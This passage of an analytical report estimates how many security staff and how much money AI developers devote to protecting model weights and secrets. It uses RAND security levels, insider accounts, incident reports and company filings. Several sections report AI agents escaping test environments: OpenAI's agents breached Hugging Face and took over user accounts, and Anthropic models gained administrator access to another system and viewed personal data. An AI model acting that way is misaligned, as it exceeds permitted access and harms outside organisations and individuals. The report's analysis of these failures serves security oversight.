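The minimum of 24 applies to companies with up to 480 employees. A company of 1,000 would need 50 people for SL3 and about 100 for SL4. The SL3 requirement also reaches 100 people at 2,000 employees, and beyond that it exceeds the SL4 figure. Since SL4 includes everything in SL3, Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, would need at least 265 people for either level. RAND evidently chose 100 with smaller companies in mind, so the figure is too low for today's developers.

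The 5% share may also be too high for them, because the rule does not account for work that doesn't increase as a company grows. In the invented example used earlier, a company of Anthropic's size needed only 3.5%.

The 5 to 10% in Anthropic's old safety framework is probably not independent confirmation of RAND's 5%. RAND published its report a few months before Anthropic published its range, and thanked Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team, in the acknowledgements. The figures also cover different people, since Anthropic's includes "security-adjacent" staff, while RAND's refers to the capacity of the security team, which might include outside help but probably excludes infrastructure engineers.

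Those engineers would do much of the work. At SL3 nobody may read the weights directly, and researchers can access them only through restricted software. One option is to let a researcher run any code on a secure server but take out only a small amount of data, such as one gigabyte a month. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 1,000 months, or more than 80 years. Thieves might need only part of the weights, in compressed form, so RAND advises companies to plan as if the model were at least ten times smaller. Copying a model one-tenth the size would still take more than eight years.

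RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. A company with 5% of its employees in security could still fail to reach SL3 if nobody rebuilt these tools to work without that access.

### Time and money for the highest levels

RAND's requirements list security measures and staff but give no prices. At SL4, a company should spend a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget on security, let the security team veto products, and have four independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the others fail.

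SL5 requires eight such layers, armed guards, and weights stored either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamper-proof devices that did not exist in 2024. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". It expected that some of the work would take years and that a company would need help from national security agencies.

The security team would account for only a small part of the cost of these levels. At the $1 million a year per person assumed earlier, 100 people would cost $100 million a year and 265 people $265 million, or 0.8% and 2.1% of Anthropic's 2025 operating costs.

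Ladish's estimate for SL5 is far higher. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he said he did not have "a super-calibrated estimate". A third of Anthropic's 2025 operating costs is $4.2 billion, almost four-fifths of what the company spent that year on everything except computing. That would pay for 4,200 people at $1 million each. If the guess is roughly right, most of the money would have to go on special hardware, buildings and less efficient computing.

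A share of the budget is also a poor basis for estimating costs in later years. Developers' budgets have grown enormously since 2024, mostly because of spending on computing, and some SL5 costs, such as designing a new device, do not grow with them. A fixed cost of $4.2 billion would be a third of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 but only 12% of those in the first nine months of 2026. Guarding more data centres would cost more, though, so the true share presumably fell by less.

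Estimates of the time needed range from one year to five. Ladish took the five-year figure from an interim version of RAND's report, which suggested that the necessary research might take that long, but he said he didn't know enough to judge whether it was true. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) shows both the United States and China moving from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027.

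The estimates differ mostly because of their assumptions. In Dean's scenario, a government makes security a top priority after a foreign state has stolen a leading model, and AI systems already do much of the research. He also drew on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where there was some consensus that SL5 would take more than six months even with that much government help. A company acting alone, without emergency powers or automated researchers, would presumably take much longer than a year.

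Protecting algorithmic secrets adds further costs, because a company must first protect its weights to a suitable level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 for secrets as a minimal burden. Level 3 adds an insider-threat programme and formal rules for classifying data. Levels 4 and 5 could require shielded facilities, background checks to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. They expect these measures to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does. They advise any company that might later need levels 4 and 5 to start planning the buildings and vetting now. A developer that followed this advice would need security managers, vetting staff and construction money years before it could claim to meet those levels.

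### Where developers stood in 2024

Ladish's "informed guess" was that most leading AI laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with a lot of variation. He thought they could stop most opportunistic attackers, but not all well-funded criminals and certainly not a determined state. He also expected that states had already stolen model weights or other important intellectual property, though he named no case.

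He had some inside knowledge, but it was old. He left Anthropic in 2022, when its security team consisted of two part-time people, and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI. His other evidence came from conversations, including some with the people writing RAND's report, so his assessment is not independent of RAND's work. By his own account, Anthropic had a few dozen security staff at the time, about the number RAND would ask for at a company with a few hundred employees. He still did not put the laboratories at SL3, so he evidently thought that a team of the right size was not enough.

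Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, and thought Google might be at level 3. Under his definition, which is stricter than RAND's, a company reaches a level only if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing its weights within two months.

Dean's main reason was insider access to model weights. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at these companies could work with the weights in their daily research. RAND's SL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights, even with limits on what they can take out. His judgment therefore depends almost entirely on the number he assumed. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in late 2024, and if only 200 of them had such access, it would have been much closer to SL3.

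Dean was more pessimistic about algorithmic secrets. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important ones, which is within the budget of the professional hackers SL2 should stop. He defined a useful theft as one kilobyte of text, compared with about two terabytes for a model. He called this a difference of about a million times, but his figures give two billion, which strengthens his point that blocking large transfers does not protect secrets.

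He also estimated how many people with access to secrets were spying or acting under pressure. He started with 0.5%, or five people out of 1,000, which was roughly the share of spies among the most important employees of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. He expected the share to peak at 1% in 2026, or 20 of the roughly 2,000 people who would then have access. These figures are based on a historical analogy, not on evidence from any AI company. If they are even roughly right, though, a handful of insider-risk staff would be looking for a dozen or more people trained not to stand out.

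Both judgments predate the security work of 2025 and 2026. Dean wrote that the main challenge in reaching level 3 was restricting fast internet connections out of data centres, and he expected companies to take this on in 2026. Anthropic says it did something similar that year by setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Insiders remain the weak point. RAND's SL3 covers them, but since May 2025 Anthropic's security standard has excluded the employees with the most access to the weights. A company can therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3 for the reason Dean gave.

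### What companies disclose

Other researchers have scored what companies publish rather than guess. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to protect unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024.

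Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The paper's detailed results give 23% and ten zeros. The whole discrepancy comes from Palantir, which is among the zeros in the abstract but has 100% in the table of scores. None of the companies that this reference covers is affected:

| Developer | Describes secure storage of weights | Describes an insider-threat programme | Describes limits on who can reach the weights | Score |
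|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

xAI had not signed the commitments, so it has no score.

A company can score zero and still have security measures. Apart from a commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues say that some may comply without showing it. Google scored half as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, although Dean thought its protection of weights might be better than theirs. Meta's zero is even less informative, because the company had published the weights of its main model. The scores also do not prove good practice. Anthropic earned its point for an insider-threat programme because its published security standard includes one, and a programme with one investigator would earn the same point as one with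 fifty.

The scores are also coarse. With only three indicators for weight security, one changed judgment moves a company's score by 33 points. Two of the researchers first scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time by chance, since about half of all the answers were "yes". The whole group then discussed and settled the disagreements.

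Wang and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that disclosure helps attackers. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could presumably disclose as much without harming themselves.

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has a similar limitation. A panel of outside experts grades the developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the grades partly reflect how willing each company is to answer. The grades also cover topics other than security, such as risk assessments and governance, and cannot be converted into staff numbers or budgets.

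### Can outsiders judge?

Ladish believes developers are far from being able to stop a determined state. Wang and colleagues address a different question and conclude that what companies have done to meet their commitments "remains highly uncertain based on public information", so both can be right.

Outsiders can conclude that developers were below SL5 without seeing inside any of them. RAND did not think that a company could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state with products already on the market, and every developer that sells access to its models runs such systems. Governments with far more experience have also failed to stop state hackers. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter through less secure contractors, and took 22 million records on people with US security clearances. A developer could have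 reached SL5 only by secretly inventing the security devices that the market lacked, which is very unlikely.

Whether a company is at SL2, SL3 or SL4 depends on facts that only insiders know, such as how many people can copy the weights and how much data can leave a cluster. Ladish relied on two-year-old experience of one company, and Dean on an assumption about access and a set of anonymous polls. Some of the people polled may work at developers, but nobody can tell which answers are theirs. The guesses are reasonable, but they are too weak to rank OpenAI against Anthropic or to show whether either company has moved up a level since they were made.

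Full access to developers' security information would not settle how much security they need. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. If the first group is right, a developer could stop at SL3 with about 5% of its staff working on security, but if the second is right, even spending a third of the budget on security would at most delay such a state. The measures that would reduce productivity most were also the most controversial.

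RAND's 2024 requirements for SL3 may be out of date. RAND asked for only two independent layers of defence because it assumed that criminals would only occasionally have unknown software flaws to exploit, while states would have many more. AI models can now find such flaws in large numbers, and if criminals get regular use of similar models, they will have an advantage that RAND expected only of states. A developer could then have all the staff and controls required for SL3 and still be unable to stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

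## What have former employees and security incidents revealed?

Former employees and security incidents have revealed more about how developers weighed security against speed than about how many people worked on security. Nearly all the detailed accounts are about OpenAI, and none gives the size of its security team or budget. The only staff figures from a former employee are those Ladish gave for Anthropic in early 2024.

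### Warnings before 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. Colleagues and a couple of leaders mostly found the memo helpful. But after a security incident he also sent it to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning.

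OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. It told employees that he had leaked information, which he says was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also says the company told him he would have received only another warning if he had not already had one over the memo. A spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to PYMNTS's *Hacker Stole Details of OpenAI’s Tech*. The reason for his firing has little bearing on whether OpenAI's security was weak. He claims that leaders called security their top priority but did not treat it as one when it needed "serious resources" or a trade-off. He gave no figures for those resources.

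Aschenbrenner says he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident. The timing matters because a warning written beforehand can't be hindsight. Fortune (2024) reports that a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system led him to send the board a memo, which fits his account if he had already written it. The dates are harder to reconcile, because OpenAI's executives told staff about that intrusion in April 2023, but the company did not announce the superalignment team, which he joined near its start, until July. He may have learned of the intrusion late, or he may have meant another incident that never became public.

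Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, made a more specific claim to a US Senate subcommittee that September. Saunders, who had resigned after three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified that for long periods the company's systems had weaknesses that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, so hundreds of engineers would have been a large part of the company. Under RAND's SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights.

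Saunders did not claim that anyone had stolen a model, or say whether OpenAI knew about the weaknesses at the time. If it didn't know, it probably had too few people looking for them. If it knew and left them open for long periods, it had either other priorities or too few people to fix them.

Both accounts predate OpenAI's current CISO, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, a month after the testimony. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI told Reuters that this repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. No outsider appears to have confirmed how well these controls work. The incident shows that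 outsiders could still reach much of OpenAI's code, but not that they could have copied the weights.

### Warnings in 2026

Reuters reported on 3 November 2026, citing five unnamed people familiar with the matter, that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work, and OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on the workplace messaging service Slack and the code-storage site GitHub. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes. OpenAI replied that it now does so.

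Some staff came away from these conversations believing that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, has written that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing the whole industry, so his remark is an opinion about incentives, not evidence of a particular decision at OpenAI.

The warnings most closely connected to an incident came from two OpenAI employees. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, describes emails in which they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They sent the emails months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that OpenAI could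 release the models on time, and the employees say no new safeguards followed. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security reports seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

These emails are better evidence than most insider accounts because the reporters saw the messages and the employees wrote them before the breach. They also describe a choice between a safeguard and a release date, which shows priorities almost directly.

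David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he oversaw safety reports on 12 launches. Only part of his criticism concerns security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wants AI developers to have enough layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, that a single mistake cannot cause a disaster. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to contain its models during tests. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems.

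In a passage that thezvi quotes, Robinson also writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also said that his team was so busy developing and testing models that it had little time for larger changes, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article that relays Business Insider. If so, OpenAI had too few safety staff for its pace of launches, though the same may not have been true of its security department.

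### What caused the incidents

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI has said that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company.

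This points to priorities more than to a shortage of people. Limiting who can read a discussion takes security staff little time and mainly affects researchers, who find it harder to share ideas. The problem also lasted for years. A Hacktron researcher told the Times that the firm's July 2026 break-in could have let him read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. OpenAI grew fast and had plenty of time to hire people for this work if it wanted to.

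Anthropic may have a similar weakness. In late October 2026 the security firm Cathedral said it had accessed Anthropic's Slack channels, where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data more narrowly, as some business contact information and a set of basic user account records. Cathedral sells security work, and within days it was a partner in OpenAI's security sprint, so it had a reason to publicise a breach of OpenAI's rival.

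The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents. The company was testing its models' hacking skills and had switched off the safeguards it normally uses in its products. OpenAI wrote in its August report that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models were reaching the internet (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). That was about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

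OpenAI seems to have seen part of the problem and not given it enough priority. That best explains the weeks between the internal team's discovery and the breach, and the answer that executives gave the two employees. The novelty of the threat does not explain either one, though few security teams would have planned before 2026 for agents that attack other companies during a test. Understaffing may have contributed, since a team that notices something odd still needs people to investigate it. OpenAI also lacked automatic systems to review and block the agents' risky actions, and building those would have taken engineers' time.

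Anthropic's incidents look most like a partner's error. According to NDTV, the company's prospectus describes four models that left their test environments and accessed outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. During tests with an outside partner, a mistake left the environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable web access. One model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and viewed an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

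It is unclear from NDTV's account whether Anthropic or the partner made the mistake. Either way, checking that a test environment is isolated takes minutes, so a larger security team would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. Anthropic now requires testers to make that check before every test, which addresses the mistake without adding many staff. The length of the sessions is a separate concern, because if the models were outside their environments for much of that time, nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. Continuous monitoring does need people or good automation.

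### Incidents that never become public

Outsiders learn of an incident only if somebody detects it and somebody makes it public. If *N* is the number of incidents at a company, *d* the share that anyone detects, and *p* the share of detected incidents that become public, then:

known incidents = *N* × *d* × *p*

Suppose one company has 10 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes 75% of those it detects. Another has 30 incidents, detects 20% and publishes half of those. The first has six publicly known incidents and the second has three, although the second had three times as many incidents. Hiring security staff should reduce the number of incidents but also raise the share detected, so a company's public record can get worse while its security improves.

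OpenAI evidently detected only some of its incidents in 2026. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that its agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, while researchers said the activity went beyond what the August report described. Frenkel and colleagues write that OpenAI's later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that the company had missed. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about its agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. That total partly reflects how hard OpenAI was looking by then, and a notified institution had not necessarily suffered a breach.

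The share of detected incidents that companies publish also varies. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion that April, but Fortune reports that it did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024. Anthropic published details of its evaluation incidents in a prospectus, where leaving out a known problem could lead to lawsuits. It also disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to read publicly available voter totals for the state of Georgia. A company that reports events this minor will have a longer list of incidents than one that reports only serious breaches.

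Incidents that harm another organisation are the most likely to become public, because the victim can detect them. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. When someone copies a developer's algorithmic secrets, the originals stay in place and there may be no outside victim to report the theft. The public record of 2026 is therefore much better evidence of how well developers contained their own agents than of how well they kept out spies.

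Prosecutions reveal some of the missing cases. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology for China. In October federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. They allege that he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". That is fair as far as finding the device goes, but the case does not show how many other insiders went unnoticed.

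### How far to trust the accounts

Aschenbrenner, Saunders and Robinson do not describe working in OpenAI's security department. They encountered its controls as users, so they could notice that a control was missing without knowing how many people were working to add it. Aschenbrenner and Saunders had also left the company before its current CISO arrived.

They also had reasons to be critical. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, Saunders was asking Congress for regulation, and Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention his resignation would attract. But speaking out could also hurt them. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he gave up almost $1 million in shares because he refused to sign the agreement OpenAI attached to them. In an open letter appended to his testimony, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept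 them from voicing concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. Whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024, and Senator Charles Grassley cited their complaint in a letter to the company.

Such agreements mean that outsiders hear from fewer people, perhaps mainly those with the strongest views. Employees who thought security was adequate had little reason to contact a reporter. But some colleagues vouch for the critics. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI alongside Robinson, called him "sober and thoughtful" and agreed that AI developers have adopted too little from safety engineering in other fields.

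The anonymous sources are harder to weigh, because the five people who spoke to Reuters and the two who spoke to the Times might overlap. But the two reports cover mostly different problems, and OpenAI has partly conceded the problems in both. It acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner before the Hugging Face breach, and it said that it "now" reviews internal tools regularly, which suggests that it previously did not. These admissions are the most reliable evidence, because a company gains little by admitting to a weakness it never had.

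The focus on OpenAI in these accounts is not good evidence that its security was the worst in the industry. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's models account for the most known incidents, about a dozen, but that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told them that OpenAI seemed to have "very bad security" but that other developers were not much better.

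### Warnings compared with later resources

If a company adds safeguards that its staff had already asked for, its earlier security was probably too weak. The table compares warnings at OpenAI with what the company did afterwards.

| Warning | When | What OpenAI did later |
|---|---|---|
| Too little protection against foreign spies | 2023 | Hired a new CISO in October 2024 |
| Staff could see sensitive work unrelated to their jobs | From before late 2022 | Restricted access, on an unstated date |
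| No regular security reviews of internal tools | Unstated | Began regular reviews, on an unstated date |
| Too little monitoring of models during tests | Months before July 2026 | Moved engineers to security in August 2026 and said it was improving live monitoring |
| Slow handling of outsiders' reports and low rewards | July to September 2026 | Announced plans for higher bug bounties in November 2026 |

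The comparison is weakest for the 2023 memo, because a growing company would probably have hired a CISO anyway. It is strongest for test monitoring, because the employees pointed out the gap before the breach and OpenAI worked on that gap afterwards.

Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT made no progress until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The company then paid $500. Hacktron received $6,500 for its findings, after Stuckey had at first called the lengths its researchers went to "pretty sad". He later apologised. The delay in handling Wardle's report suggests that too few people were reading reports or that they were sorting them badly, while the low payments reflect a choice about spending.

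Later spending can make an earlier shortfall look larger than it was. AI models became much better at hacking during 2026, so a team that was large enough in January might have been too small by August. Public anger can also push a company to do more than its risks require. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI described its post-breach work on network isolation, monitoring and access controls as continued investment, which implies that some of it was already under way. Anthropic began moving engineers to security in April, before it disclosed its evaluation incidents, so public pressure over those incidents can't explain the move.

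OpenAI's August reassignment is the best clue to whether the company had too few people who could do security work or had assigned them to other work. If Reuters's source is right that a quarter of its production engineers moved to security within weeks of the breach, OpenAI already employed people who could do much of the work, and managers could have moved them when staff first raised the alarm. That would mean the shortage came mostly from how OpenAI assigned its staff. The company may still have lacked specialists, since production engineers can restrict access and harden servers but can't quickly replace experienced insider-risk investigators or people who know how foreign intelligence services operate.

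## How do Western and Chinese developers differ in security resources?

Public evidence does not show whether Western or Chinese developers put more people or money into security. Most of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the visible differences between developers depend more on how a company is organised and what it keeps secret than on its country.

| | Stand-alone | Part of a larger company |
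|---|---|---|
| Western | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory, xAI |
| Chinese | DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent |

### Dividing up a group's security staff

To estimate how much of a corporate group's central security department protects its AI laboratory, an outsider has to choose a rule for dividing the department up.

Figures for SpaceX, which owns xAI, show how much it matters whether a comparison uses the whole group or only its AI unit. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports more than 22,000 full-time employees on 31 March 2026, without dividing them among rockets, satellites and AI. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, AI took $7.72 billion of the group's $10.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Tunguz, a technology investor, reports that in 2025 the AI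 unit had $12.7 billion of capital spending and brought in $3.2 billion of the group's $18.7 billion in revenue.

Suppose that SpaceX's central security department has 400 people and that its AI unit employs 4,000. Both numbers are invented. The other figures in this calculation come from SpaceX.

| Rule for dividing the 400 | AI unit's share | Security staff assigned to AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| By revenue in 2025 | 17% | 68 |
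| By staff | 18% | 73 |
| By capital spending in 2025 | 61% | 245 |
| By capital spending in early 2026 | 76% | 306 |

This example uses capital spending as a proxy for computing, because most of what the AI unit buys is presumably chips and the buildings that house them. Allocating security staff by computing gives the unit about four times as many as allocating them by headcount. The unit's security share would be 1.8% under the headcount rule, far below RAND's 5%, and about 7.6% under the computing rule, well above it. Under the computing rule, the number of security staff assigned to AI also rises by a quarter between 2025 and early 2026, even though the example includes no hiring.

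Each rule suits part of the work, since laptops and background checks depend on the number of employees, while guarding servers and watching network traffic depend more on the amount of computing. If *a* is the part of the work that depends on people, *s* the AI unit's share of staff and *c* its share of computing, then:

AI unit's share of security = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

If the work divides evenly, the AI unit's share is 47%, or 189 people. SpaceX could measure *a* by asking its security staff to record their time, but outsiders have to guess it.

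The formula also ignores the security needs of the group's other businesses. SpaceX launches military satellites, and some of its government contracts require security clearances for its sites and protections that meet Defense Department standards. Much of its security department may therefore have little to do with xAI's Grok models. Even a published figure for the AI unit would not cover xAI alone, because the unit also includes the social network X, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes.

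We could instead estimate how many security staff the group would no longer need if it closed the laboratory. This number is often smaller than either rule suggests, because the group needs staff to monitor its systems overnight anyway. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company needed 25 security staff at any size, plus three for every 100 employees. A laboratory of 1,000 people would need 55 on its own, but might add only 30 to a group that already had the first 25. A small dedicated team at Google DeepMind would therefore be less worrying than a team of the same size at a stand-alone developer.

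Company-wide security figures can be very large without showing how many people protect AI models. In 2024 Microsoft said that its Secure Future Initiative had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working on it full time, more than six times Anthropic's entire workforce in September 2026. That figure covers work on Windows, the Azure cloud and everything else Microsoft makes, not just its AI models.

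### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No count of Google DeepMind's security staff is known. In August 2021, Google promised to spend $10 billion on cybersecurity across the whole company over five years, or $2 billion a year. If Google DeepMind had 5,000 of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees and used 30% of its computing, its share of the $2 billion would be $53 million by staff or $600 million by computing. Neither figure would show how much is spent on protecting Google DeepMind, because the promise included work on open-source software and training for the public, which mostly protects others.

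Google DeepMind has some security management of its own. In 2025 its vice president of security was John Flynn, a former security chief at Uber. But many of the secrets it relies on are held elsewhere in Google. The engineer whom a US jury convicted in January 2026 had taken files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. A count of DeepMind's own security staff would probably have left out the people responsible for protecting those files.

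Meta's best-known figure is even broader. In late 2023 the company said that about 40,000 people worked on "safety and security" and that it had spent more than $20 billion on this work since 2016. The 40,000 included thousands of outside reviewers who check posts on Facebook and Instagram, so the employees among them made up less than 60% of Meta's workforce of about 67,000 at the time. The figure is also larger than the broad count used earlier, and nobody outside Meta can tell from it how many people protect the company's AI models.

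The most precise security figures that Meta and Alphabet publish are for protecting their chief executives, because US rules require listed companies to report the benefits they give to senior managers. For 2024, Meta reported more than $20 million for Mark Zuckerberg's security, and Alphabet reported about $8 million for Sundar Pichai's. SpaceX spent at most $30,095 in 2025 on security equipment at the home of its president, Gwynne Shotwell. Outsiders can learn little from these figures about how the companies protect model weights. A similar disclosure rule for security departments would give outsiders most of the information they now try to estimate.

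SpaceX's filing is more useful on what xAI has to defend. The engineers who design and train Grok work in Palo Alto, California, and the company has large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. Because these are its own sites, xAI should need more physical security staff than an otherwise similar developer that rents its computing. Some of these staff may also protect other companies' work, because SpaceX plans to sell spare computing capacity.

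SpaceX also warns investors that people working for foreign states target its industries, and that hackers or its own employees could take its trade secrets. Like Anthropic's, these warnings don't show how well the company has prepared. In 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published a secret key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that for two months the key could have given anyone access to private models, some of them apparently built for work with SpaceX's and Tesla's internal data.

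### What the Hong Kong filings contain

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have published more about themselves than most. Zhipu trades under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports 1,094 permanent employees, without a breakdown by function. Its income statement uses much the same headings as an American one and has no line for security:

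| Operating cost in 2025 | Million yuan | Security work it might include |
|---|---:|---|
| Research and development | 3,180 | Security engineers, and the protection that computing suppliers include in their price |
| General and administrative | 505 | Office security, investigations and legal compliance |
| Cost of revenue | 428 | Protecting the service that customers use |
| Selling and marketing | 391 | Answering customers' questions about security |

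The Chinese company is no more secretive than Anthropic on this point, and it is slightly more open about pay. It publishes its total pay bill, 1.363 billion yuan (about $195 million) including shares, and the pay of its security staff must be lower than that. For Anthropic, the equivalent upper limit is the $5.32 billion it spent in 2025 on everything except computing.

Pay differences also make it misleading to compare security budgets across countries. Zhipu's average cost per employee was about 1.25 million yuan, or $180,000. If 5% of its staff worked in security at that average, they would cost about $10 million a year. The same share of Anthropic's staff would cost $265 million at the $1 million per person assumed earlier. Anthropic would have about five times as many security staff but spend 27 times as much on them. The $1 million is only an assumption, and experienced specialists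 at Zhipu presumably earn more than its average, but most of the gap would still reflect pay.

Share-based pay also distorts comparisons over time. Zhipu's expense for it rose from 24 million yuan in 2024 to 558 million in 2025, so a security team could have cost much more without growing.

Zhipu's headcount has also changed quickly. Caixin Global (2025), in a digest it labels as AI-generated, reports that the company had around 800 staff in mid-2025, down from nearly 1,000. If that is right, Zhipu added almost 300 people in six months, and a security team that stayed the same size would have shrunk by more than a quarter as a share of the workforce.

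Zhipu also did not list security among its planned uses for the money it raised. According to a copy of the prospectus published by saranormous, it planned to spend 70% on research and development for AI models, and 10% each on its online platform, partnerships and investments, and general purposes. Anthropic's list of planned uses omits security too, so this does not set Zhipu apart. Zhipu could fund security engineers under any of its headings except perhaps partnerships.

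Zhipu's annual announcement lists 12 principal risks, including its reliance on outside computing suppliers and its possible failure to protect its intellectual property, but not cyberattacks or model theft. However, the list is a summary that refers readers to the prospectus for details, and Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors were written for the United States, where shareholders sue much more often.

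MiniMax is smaller, with 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That is about 285 people, close to the figure of around 300 in Reuters' *MiniMax passes Hong Kong stock exchange listing hearing, document shows*. The other 100 or so do everything else, including sales, finance and law. Security engineers could be in either group.

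RAND's staffing rule for SL3 gives a sense of how heavy security would be for companies this small:

| Developer | Employees | RAND's minimum security team for SL3 | Share of employees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax | 385 | 24 | 6.2% |
| Zhipu | 1,094 | 55 | 5.0% |
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | 265 | 5.0% |

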